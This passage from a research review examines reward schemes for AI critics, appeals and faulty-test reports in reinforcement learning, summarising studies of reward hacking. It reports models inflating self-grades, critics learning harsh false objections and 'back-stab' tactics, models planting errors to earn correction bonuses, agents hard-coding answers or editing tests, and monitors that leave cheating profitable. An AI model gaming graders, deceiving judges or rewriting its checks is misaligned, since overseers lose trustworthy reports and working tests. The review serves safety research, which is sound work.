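But u is the chance that the adjudicator upholds the appeal, which can differ greatly from the chance that the appeal is right. If the adjudicator upholds 25 percent of false appeals and half of sound ones, a policy minimises its penalty by stating 25 percent when it knows its appeal is false and 50 percent when it knows its appeal is sound. Developers could infer what the policy believes about the test from these forecasts only if they knew the adjudicator's error rates, and measuring those requires cases where they already know the truth.

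This kind of training can work well when the outcome being forecast matches the truth. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same (62.1 and 63.0 percent). They checked each answer against a known correct one, so an honest forecast of the outcome was also an honest forecast of whether the answer was true.

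The second term in the formula, u(1 − u), creates another problem because it is zero both for an appeal that is certain to succeed and for one that is certain to fail. If a policy has to appeal and its only reward is a Brier score, it can score perfectly by filing nonsense appeals and predicting that they will fail. Tan and colleagues found the equivalent behaviour in models trained to answer questions, which deliberately gave wrong answers with low confidence under some reward schemes.

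Adding a reward for being right removes that incentive. With the reward Damani and colleagues used, an appeal with probability u of success and an honest forecast earns u − u(1 − u), or u², on average, so an appeal that is more likely to succeed always earns more. Tan and colleagues proved that the Brier penalty must not have more weight than the reward for a correct answer. If it had twice the weight, an appeal with a 40 percent chance of success would earn −0.08 on average, while a nonsense appeal with an honest forecast of failure would earn 0.

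Neither version of the reward gives the policy a good basis for deciding whether to appeal. With the Brier penalty alone, silence carries no penalty, while an appeal with an 80 percent chance of success loses 0.16 on average. With the combined reward, any appeal with some chance of success earns more than silence. Developers could subtract 0.25 from the reward for each appeal, so that appealing would earn more than silence only above a 50 percent chance of success. But a policy that never appealed would still make no forecasts for developers to check. The proposal therefore forces appeals at random moments, which produces forecasts in cases where the policy had chosen silence.

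### Why the policy can't be its own adjudicator

Using the policy itself as the adjudicator would take the fewest resources. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

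On one-sentence summaries of news articles, the self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92. The excess was about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward, so ordinary overconfidence accounted for much of the inflation, and the reward made it worse. Inflation was much smaller when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clearer. One model learned to do arithmetic fairly well while inflating its grades, so good work doesn't prove that the grades are accurate.

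A policy that sets its own reward earns more by always awarding itself 1 than by grading imperfect work honestly. An appeal gives the policy less control because someone else rules on it. But the policy writes the text the adjudicator reads, so it can still influence its reward without improving its work.

### Demonstrations and planted faults

A demonstrated exploit, such as the pair of bad Fibonacci programs, leaves little room for that influence, because running it shows whether it works. False reports should therefore rarely succeed, so developers can keep the penalty small without giving such reports a positive expected reward.

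Some faults can be confirmed without a judge. One reader of *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment* pointed out that a policy that has escaped its isolated environment, or read the test's secret answers, has data or permissions it shouldn't have. An ordinary program could confirm this immediately and give the reward. Confirming that a test has an unintended trivial solution is harder, because someone has to decide what the test's author intended.

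Developers know in advance whether an objection is sound if they use tests that either contain a planted fault or are known to be secure. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* suggests gaining confidence that a test is secure by making its task harder and checking that models trained to hack well still can't cheat. It also suggests a simple modification that can make any of many secure tests insecure, so that developers don't have to plant each fault separately. This should also make it harder for the policy to tell that a fault was planted.

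Developers can also use planted faults to measure the error rates in the payoff condition. If adjudicators uphold 250 of 1,000 reports about tests that developers know are secure, the penalty on hard tasks must be at least 0.27. This estimate may be wrong for natural faults, because a policy's mistakes about them may be more plausible than its false reports about simple tests.

### An outside check on one fault

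A critic can also name a single fault for an external validator to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short biographies and another to pick out a fact that was likely to be wrong. A validator then compared that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic received a reward of 1 and the writer received 0. Otherwise the rewards were reversed. For code, the critic proposed a test case that the program might fail.

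The rewards add up to one, as in the DeepMind debates, where Kenton and colleagues found that nitpicks could win some of the judge's votes. Here, a convincing objection earns the critic nothing unless the validator confirms the specific fault.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. For code, the average score on several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 with another. The best competing methods scored 52.3 and 55.9, respectively. These gains are small, but the critic's method used only 9 percent of the training problems.

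The validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's accuracy on biographies fell from 61.9 percent before training to 60.7 percent. With the real validator, it rose to 81.7 percent. Even with the real validator, accuracy can dip early in training, before the critic has learned to find real errors. In the Qwen3-8B run, it fell from 65.3 to 64.1 percent before recovering.

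Training the critic also mattered. On code, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent in three rounds when the critic was fixed (not trained), as the policy learned to avoid the faults that critic usually looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. On the biographies, the fixed critic appeared to do slightly better, with 82.5 percent of facts correct, but this was partly because the writer stated fewer facts.

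This reward teaches a critic which fault to name, but it can't teach the critic when not to object. The critic has to name a fault every time, and it gets no reward for a wrong objection but no penalty either. It also gets the same reward for identifying a wrong birth month as for identifying a false accusation of murder.

Many tasks have no outside validator, so a model has to judge the critic's objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that the objection improves the judge's verdicts when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge can use the critic's argument. In the payoff condition, even a good argument doesn't help sound objections succeed if the judge can't use it.

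### Whether the answer improves

Another way to judge a critique is to see whether it helps. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had one model answer maths problems, a critic comment on its answers, and the first model revise them. Only the critic was learning. They tried three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the original, which gives 1, 0 or −1.
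- 1 if a wrong answer becomes correct, 0.2 if a correct answer stays correct, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards produced critics that were too conservative. They tended to make the model keep its answers, which preserved correct ones but left many errors in place. The third reward produced overly aggressive critics, which fixed more errors but also led the model to abandon more correct answers.

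The reward values help explain this. The second reward subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change, so it creates the same incentives as the first. Under both, the loss from ruining a correct answer equals the gain from fixing a wrong one. If a critique is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to ruin a correct one, criticizing raises the expected reward only when the original is more likely wrong than right. Under the third reward, ruining an answer reduces the reward by only 0.2, so criticizing raises the expected reward once the chance that the original is wrong exceeds one in six. In practice, ruining a correct answer is probably easier than fixing a wrong one, which would make critics more cautious under all three rewards.

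Each reward made critics better at recognising either correct or wrong answers, but worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it received a reward of 1 if it judged the original answer correctly. In the second, it received 1 if the revised answer was correct, plus 0.2 if it judged the original answer correctly.

A 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.9 percent of a standard set of competition maths problems without a critic and 48.6 percent after revising with this one. With the best critic trained only on revisions, it solved 46.1 percent. The two critics differed more in the accuracy of their verdicts, which was 82.8 percent for this critic and 69.3 percent for the other. When the team removed both the reward for correct verdicts and a penalty that kept the critic close to its first-stage version from the second stage,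 verdict accuracy fell to 77.7 percent.

The developers still needed ground truth, because they used the known answers to decide whether a revision was better. For essays or advice, a judge would have to decide, and the critic could earn its reward by steering the revision towards whatever the judge likes.

### Known answers

If developers know the correct answers, they can score the ruling on an objection directly. In Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a model answers a question and then, in a separate context, makes the best case against its own answer. It has to do this even when the answer looks correct. It then rules on whether the answer proposed by that objection is right, and gives a final answer. Leaving out penalties for bad formatting and an extra bonus for finding the correct answer when both earlier ones were wrong, its reward is

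first answer correct + final answer correct + 0.4 × ruling correct − 0.5 × gave up a correct answer − 0.5 × refused a correct objection

Each item in the reward is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. If the first answer is right and the objection is wrong, the model earns 2.4 for keeping its answer and ruling correctly, and 0.5 for giving in. If the first answer is wrong and the objection is right, it earns 1.4 for accepting the objection and −0.5 for refusing it. The difference is 1.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing from a general habit of giving in or holding firm.

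Before this training, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answer only 53.3 percent of the time when another model challenged it with a wrong one. When the challenger was right, it ended with the correct answer 84.1 percent of the time. It therefore seems to have often given in without weighing the objection. When eleven leading models challenged it after the training, it gave up correct answers an average of 25.3 percentage points less often than versions trained by more ordinary methods. For Gemma-2 9B, the improvement was 36.1 points.

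Training never rewarded the model for objecting, so the model had no incentive to make false objections. The method is therefore better suited to training an adjudicator than to training a policy to raise objections. The content of the objections still mattered, because removing it and the training signal that depended on it reduced the gain by half to two thirds.

Other methods use known answers to reward the critic itself. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer a maths problem and a critic read their answers before giving its own. Ignoring a small adjustment for length, the critic's training signal was

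2 × (critic correct − share of the other models that were correct)

A correct critic gets a reward of 2 if all the others were wrong and 0 if they were all right, so correcting errors earns more than agreeing. Accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 41.9 percent. But the amount subtracted for the others' results is the same whatever the critic answers, so it changes how much each problem contributes to training, but not which answer earns the most on a given problem.

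In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) had a model question its own solution by asking, for example, what would follow if a particular step were wrong. The model then worked out alternative solutions. The reward was a weighted sum of one term for correctness and another for repairing an error in the first solution, minus a penalty for incoherence. Parab describes the method as needing no verifier, but the correctness reward came from known answers.

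The gains on school maths problems were small. With two rounds of questions, a 1-billion-parameter model improved by 2.7 percentage points, but a third round reduced the gain to 0.9 points. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved by about 0.2 points. More self-criticism apparently added noise, even though the developers could check the final answers.

Known answers are also a limited remedy for a faulty grader. If the stored answer is wrong, as in the test that expects 54 for the tenth Fibonacci number, the training will penalise a sound objection. Developers can use these methods to teach a model to judge objections on questions whose stored answers they trust, but they have to hope that the skill carries over to other questions.

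### Rechecking answers without an appeal

Developers can also recheck a grader's decisions without asking the policy to object. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this an appeals mechanism in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A maths checker marks each answer first. The training program then sends a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model, which can overturn the rejections. In one analysis cited in the paper, more than 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct.

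Simply changing the overturned scores led to lower average accuracy on six maths benchmarks than the ordinary checker did for three of the four models tested. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 30.1 percent instead of 31.6. One possible reason is that the small model upheld too many wrong answers. Using an LLM judge as the only grader gave worse results than the ordinary checker for all four models.

The rechecks were more useful for estimating how often the checker rejects correct answers. Suppose it accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If the program rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 10, that implies about 100 wrong rejections among the 600. If the 400 accepted answers are all correct, the checker has rejected 100 of 500 correct answers, or 20 percent.

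Cai and colleagues then use this rate, r, to weight each answer in training. An accepted answer gets a weight of r and a rejected one gets r − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The checker accepts 80 percent of correct answers, so their average weight is zero. It rejects nearly all wrong answers, so their average is about −0.8. Training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong answers without, on average, punishing correct ones.

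With this correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.7 percent accuracy, and all four models did better than with the ordinary checker. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. In a test with a 20 percent rate of artificial errors, estimates between 10 and 30 percent gave similar results.

Random rechecks have an advantage over appeals filed by the policy, because the policy can't choose which cases to include. If it appeals only its strongest cases, a high success rate is weak evidence of the grader's overall error rate. But a random sample may miss a rare fault that the policy can already identify, and rechecking only rejected answers can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted.

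### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A policy can earn a reward for a bad objection even when the adjudicator's verdict is correct. Suppose the test in the Fibonacci task expects the tenth number to be 54, when the right value is 55, and the policy objects that it should be 89. An adjudicator asked only whether the test is wrong would correctly say yes. The policy would earn its bonus, and developers who followed its explanation would replace one wrong value with another.

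Models that compare two answers often pick the right one for flawed reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, examined cases where a judge had picked the answer that people preferred. The judge's critique was still flawed in 26.1 percent of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example about the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and chose the better-organised one. A person had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

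Correct answers reached by bad reasoning were rare in maths, where a model is unlikely to find the right number that way. But a judge choosing between two options can be right half the time by guessing. A ruling on an objection also usually has only two outcomes, so rewarding the outcome alone will reward many lucky guesses and bad arguments.

These percentages depend on how the team defined a flawed critique. They had a language model compare each critique with one written by a person, so a valid point that the person hadn't made could count as a flaw. In a check on 49 critiques, the model agreed with the team's own labels 92 percent of the time when it compared the main points, and 73 percent of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound. An adjudicator asked to judge an objection's reasoning without a human example may therefore make many mistakes.

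The team changed the reward so that a judge earned nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and more if its main criticisms also matched the person's. In tests with two models, this produced better judges than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained another model on a smaller set of them to predict the reward. They had to keep updating that model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

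## Whether rewarding objections produces false ones

When false objections are rewarded, a model can learn to make them by trial and error. Most of the evidence on whether models do so comes from debates, in which a critic attacks an answer, rather than from models that appeal their own scores or report faulty tests.

### A critic that attacked every solution

In 2026, a research team had Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, play both sides of a zero-sum debate about competition mathematics. In their protocol, called propose-critique-decide, a proposer writes a solution, a critic comments on it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic responds once more before the judge decides.

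The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Both versions of the debate made the proposer's solutions more accurate than when this judge scored them without a critic, but less accurate than when the reward was based on the true answers.

Meanwhile, in the longer version, the judge's share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to write extremely harsh critiques whether or not the solution was good, for example calling it "not sufficient as a proof". It also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct and then call it "INCORRECT" in its last, which the team calls a back-stab. The tactic probably works because the proposer has nothing to rebut when its turn comes and no chance to reply afterwards.

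A stronger judge still came to reject correct solutions, but more gradually. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start. With this judge, the proposer was about equally accurate with or without a critic.

Solutions improved even while the judge was rejecting good ones because training depends only on differences between scores. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, the same advantage as if the judge accepted 95 percent of correct solutions and 80 percent of wrong ones. The proposer can keep learning until the judge rejects nearly everything and the difference disappears. The false critiques therefore do less harm if developers discard the critic after training, as in the DeepMind experiments,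 than if they want to use its objections.

The team blames two features of the game. First, the critic gets no reward for honesty. It loses if it concedes that a correct solution is correct, so even a small chance of fooling the judge makes attacking the better choice. In the payoff condition for objections, the penalty for a false objection and the reward for silence are both zero. Second, the critic has the last word in both versions of the game. Long turns may have contributed too. Each could run to 768 tokens, several times the 150 words that DeepMind allowed its critic after longer critiques had overwhelmed the judge.

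They suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, which would be easy to enforce, or penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. But a judge fooled by the critique may also be wrong about whether the proposer has shown this. The team doesn't know whether these fixes would make the protocol robust or just lead to subtler failures.

The published results come from a single random seed. The team also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and didn't test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains. The gain in accuracy is therefore provisional. The finding about false critiques is more secure, because the critic behaved the same way with both judges and DeepMind's critic developed similar habits.

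### When people rate the critiques

Two years earlier, OpenAI had found that critics it rewarded differently also invented faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors rated the critiques, a reward model learned to predict their ratings, and the critic was trained to score well with the reward model. It was therefore rewarded for critiques that people thought were good, rather than for persuading a judge that the code was bad.

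Raters often can't tell whether an obscure criticism is right. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into the code first and described them in writing, so that raters had something to check critiques against. The contractors were also asked to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. Raters agreed more about which critiques were better when they had a known bug to refer to than when the code was unmodified. Critiques of unmodified code also produced worse critics.

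On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But the model also invented bugs and nitpicked. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, so asking for shorter critiques would also have removed some true objections. Instead, the team generated several critiques and chose between them using the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. This gave fewer invented bugs for a given number of real ones, but the team still had to decide how many invented bugs to accept in order to catch more real ones.

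Adding a person helped more. Contractors who edited the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. This suggests that experienced programmers, given enough time, can filter out false objections more easily than they can find bugs.

Later work had a model do some of this filtering. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's. This discourages it from faulting good proofs, because it earns nothing if it gives a perfect proof 0. But on a flawed proof, it could invent faults and still earn the full reward by giving the right score.

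To close this gap, the DeepSeek team trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Because the same ratings were part of the reward, some of this improvement may come from the verifier learning to earn high ratings. Still, the meta-verifier had a narrower task than a judge in a debate, since it checked particular faults, which Shao and colleagues consider easier than finding them.

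### When a judge resists a false critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) reports that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The researchers did not train the critic, and it was free to agree with the proposer.

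In three of the five pairs, debate led the judge to accept wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than when only the proposer argued, while it rejected right answers about as often. Debate did not help in the other two pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Those critics were much better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this more familiar advantage is not enough for debate to help.

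The researchers also examined how judges reached their verdicts. When the verdict was correct, the judges in the three successful pairs had done some checking of their own in at least 78 percent of cases, with or without a critic. In one of the other pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B. The judge checked in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it treated the critic's argument as testimony to summarise.

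These conditions explain when a judge benefits from a critic whose goal is accuracy, but they are less informative about whether the judge could resist one rewarded for winning. The critics had no such reward, so their mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers rather than inventing faults in right ones.

The team's later results are less reassuring. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and found that debate helped in five of eight pairings. But in the one programming pair where debate had helped, the judge identified 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. This judge had seemed to check almost everything, but the high checking rates were for its correct verdicts, so they don't show how often it checked when the critic misled it.

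Part of the drop comes from question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong about the hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they had told it to verify the solution for itself. If so, the critics improved its verdicts mainly because they were usually right, and a critic that learned to bluff would remove that benefit. One reader objected that this wasn't debate, just a grader with extra steps. The researchers agreed that their version isn't adversarial and plan to train debaters with both kinds of reward.

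### Choosing the harshest critique without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested what happens when a critic tries harder to win. Instead of training models, it used *best-of-n* selection, a cheaper method that generates n outputs and keeps the one that scores best. A larger n imitates stronger training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The instructions forbade the critic to concede, even if the solution was correct. A weaker open model then judged every pair of solution and critique.

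On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critique prevented this, even though the critic had to attack good solutions too. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference to accuracy. A follow-up found that in most settings, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques was far more useful. If this holds up, developers could get most of a critic's benefit without rewarding it for winning, which would remove its incentive to lie.

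Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Replies did not help the pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. They are therefore not a reliable defence against false critiques.

The most effective critiques contained a counterexample. In one problem, a random walk starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with N arms, each M steps long. The task is to find the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer's program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). One critique calculated 6 for two arms of length 1, which matched the formula, but still claimed the formula was probably wrong. The judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. Another critique got 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

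The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four more on average to reach the other. The program was wrong, but the critique that led the judge to reject it was also wrong. Any number that contradicted the formula was enough for the judge, which apparently didn't check which number was right. An invented counterexample might have led it to reject a correct program too. Running the program on a case with a known answer would be a better safeguard than asking a judge to read the arithmetic.

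Best-of-n selection can also miss the most worrying behaviour. It chooses among critiques the model already produces for one question, so it can't discover a style of attack that works on every question, as the harsh critic did during training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit. Choosing harsher critiques had no effect, but this is weak evidence that training a critic to win is harmless.

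### Planting errors in order to find them

Rewarding a model for correcting its own work creates a different problem, because the model can get more reward by making mistakes on purpose and then fixing them.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model answers the same question twice. In the second stage of training, each correct answer earns 1, and the second attempt also earns a bonus equal to α × (second score − first score). Abbasloo and Cheng set α to 10 when they used SCoRe for comparison. With that setting, two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11.

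The original experiments show no clear sign that the model planted errors in its first attempts. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent on the first attempt and from 41.4 to 64.4 percent on the second. An earlier stage of training, which penalises the model when its first attempts drift from those it gave before training, may have helped prevent planted errors. The researchers added that stage to fix a different problem, which was that models trained without it learned not to revise their first answers.

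A smaller bonus did make first attempts worse in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), where a model writes code to reproduce a pictured chart, sees the result and revises the code. When the reward depended only on the quality of the second attempt, 91.8 percent of the first programs ran without errors. With a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second attempt scored higher than the first, only 64.5 percent of the first programs ran, compared with 96.0 percent of the second. The share of charts that improved between attempts rose from 3.4 to 87.5 percent, but the final charts were hardly any better than without the bonus.

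The model had learned to start with a poor program. Attempts that happened to start this way earned more reward, so training made them more common. The model didn't need to plan this or understand the bonus.

Giving the first attempt half the weight of the second brought the share of first programs that ran up to 96.5 percent. But the model then improved only 2.2 percent of its charts and repeated its code more than half the time. It worked better to generate one first attempt, produce several revisions of it, and train only on the revisions. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) uses a similar safeguard. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second try succeeds, only the words of the reflection earn a reward, so training doesn't directly encourage a worse first attempt.

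Abbasloo and Cheng also report that models can plant errors in their first answers, an exploit they say "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They checked that their final models' first answers had not become less accurate, and their reward helps explain why. A wrong first answer never earns more than a right one that the model defends, and it earns as much only if the objection is also wrong and the model still finds the right answer.

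The DeepSeek team's reward leaves a wider margin between a sound proof and a bad one whose faults the model admits. Their model writes a proof and then reviews it, with the proof counting for 0.76 of the reward and the review for 0.24. A sound proof that the model correctly calls sound earns 1. A worthless proof earns at most 0.24 if the model admits its faults, and nothing if the model calls it sound. The model earns the review's share for judging its proof accurately, not for finding errors in it.

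Reports of faulty tests would need similar protection. A policy that can edit its test files could break a test and then earn the bonus for reporting it. Developers could prevent this by checking each report against a copy of the test that the policy can't change.

### What separates the useful critics from the misleading ones

Both experiments that trained critics to win a judge's votes, DeepMind's and the propose-critique-decide runs, produced false objections. False objections were less of a problem where either the critic had no reward for winning or someone checked the faults it named. The judge's ability also matters, but a good judge seems only to delay false objections if the critic keeps training against it.

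The reward is probably the more important of the two, but these experiments can't prove it because they also differed in their models, tasks and length limits. Kenton and colleagues did change only the critic's reward when they trained it with the true answers, but they tested whether a critic can learn to be useful, not how often it makes false objections when it can concede.

A better test would repeat the propose-critique-decide runs with three reward schemes for the critic. The first critic would be rewarded for votes against the solution, as before. The second would have to name a specific fault or concede. It would gain if the judge confirmed the fault, lose if the judge rejected it, and receive a small reward for conceding when the judge accepted the solution. The third would follow the same rules, but an answer key and an outside check of each fault would replace the judge's verdicts.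 The researchers would then count how often each critic objected to correct solutions.

If the second critic's false attacks stayed rare as training continued, penalties and a reward for conceding would be enough, even with an imperfect judge. If false attacks became common for the second critic but not the third, the second critic would have learned to fool the judge about individual faults too, and developers would need outside checks like those in RLAC. The experiment should include a weak and a strong judge and run well past step 50, after which the first critic's false attacks took hold. The original 100-step runs cost about $250 each, so 30 runs of that length, covering three rewards, two judges and five random seeds, would cost about $7,500. Repeating the experiment with secure and deliberately broken tests in place of solutions would show whether the answer also holds for policies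 that report faulty tests.

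## Whether a channel for objections reduces cheating or teaches it

Rewarding a policy for reporting faulty tests could make it better at cheating even if every report were true, as Dearnaley conceded. Supporters expect the policy to report faulty tests instead of cheating. There is evidence for both views, but none comes from a policy trained with rewards for reporting.

### Agents that could report a faulty test

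The most direct test involved no training. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave finished models nine hard programming problems with faulty tests. For example, one problem had many correct answers, but its checker accepted only its stored reference answer. The models could read and edit the test files. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the model hard-coded an answer or changed the tests.

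Gomez gave some agents a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, some a written policy that prohibited hard-coded answers and edited tests, some both, and some neither. In the report, agents described the problem, what they had tried and what the reviewer should look at. Eight models from five companies, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each made 45 attempts under each condition, for a total of 360 per condition.

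| Condition | Attempts with reward hacking | Same, not counting edited tests with a correct solution | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | no tool |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% | 4.7% | no tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. One of them hacked slightly more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The agents solved about as many problems with both as with neither (52.5 and 50.6 percent). A brief instruction not to hack, without the tool or the full policy, lowered the hacking rate only to 16.9 percent.

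The policy reduced hacking more than the tool did. The tool's effect also looks smaller if we exclude attempts in which an agent edited a faulty test but still wrote a correct solution. Adding the tool to the policy then reduced the number of hacks from 17 to 13, which could easily be chance. Some of the excluded edits were arguably repairs, although agents mentioned them in their answers in only 3 of 95 cases.

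The wording of the instructions may also explain part of the effect, and a neutral description of the tool might have worked less well. Agents with the tool read that a report was always better than gaming the tests. Those with both the tool and the policy also read that they had to report a conflict and that reporting didn't count as failing. There were also only nine problems, and hacking rates varied widely between them. With neither the tool nor the policy, agents hacked in 2.5 percent of attempts at one problem and 77.5 percent at another.

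Still, the experiment shows that models often notice a fault without reporting it. Across all the conditions, agents mentioned a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 percent of attempts, but in their submitted answers in only 12 percent. When they had the tool, their reports identified the fault in 10 percent of attempts where monitoring their reasoning and comments had not. OpenAI describes a similar case from its own training, in which an agent asked to recreate a software package found an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface. The agent wondered in its reasoning whether this was a "grading integrity issue", then copied the original package and received a high reward.

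Other evidence suggests that some models cheat partly because they lack an alternative. In a study of OpenAI's o3 and other models on a difficult task, the models often took another option instead of cheating, even when that option carried the same penalty as losing.

### How often the reports were false

Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them correctly identified the fault. That is impressive, but it doesn't tell us how often agents would complain about a sound test, because Gomez offered the tool only on problems with faulty ones. (Gomez also writes that one Gemini model reported some problems with no known fault, which is hard to reconcile with a count that lists all its reports as accurate.)

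The difference matters because most tests in a large training run are presumably sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests are faulty, and agents report a fifth of the faulty tests and 2 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers would receive 10 true reports and 19 false ones. Rewarding reports could increase the number of false ones, whereas these agents gained nothing from a false report. Gomez warns that agents might misuse a channel in other settings, and cites an experiment in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

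For models already in use, a channel combined with a clear rule looks worth having. It takes little effort to add, needs no retraining and helps developers find faults they would otherwise miss. But the experiment can't show what happens when training rewards the reports.

### Penalties and screening

Other remedies have been tested in training, and their results give some idea of what a reporting channel would have to outperform. One team built an environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to cheat without being asked to. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the model's program, and the model could pass by writing its own function with that name. The model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of answers before training, and it cheated on about 79 percent of problems after 200 training steps.

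The team then added a monitor to detect cheating and tried two ways of handling the answers it flagged. A *penalty* cancelled the reward for passing, while *screening* dropped the answer from training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near zero and screening kept it at 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, and the team doesn't know why.

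Screening worked slightly less well because it removed only the answers that would have failed if the model hadn't replaced the test function. The model also replaced the function when its program was correct, and those answers still earned a reward, so it kept doing this.

Penalties can fail when the monitor makes mistakes. In this environment, a pass earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. If a monitor catches 90 percent of cheating and cancels the 3 points, the average reward for cheating is

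0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong program earns only 0.5, so cheating still earns more on average. The model learned to cheat in one of three runs with a monitor of about this accuracy, and the cheating rate averaged 15 percent across the three. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also punish honest programs more harshly when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

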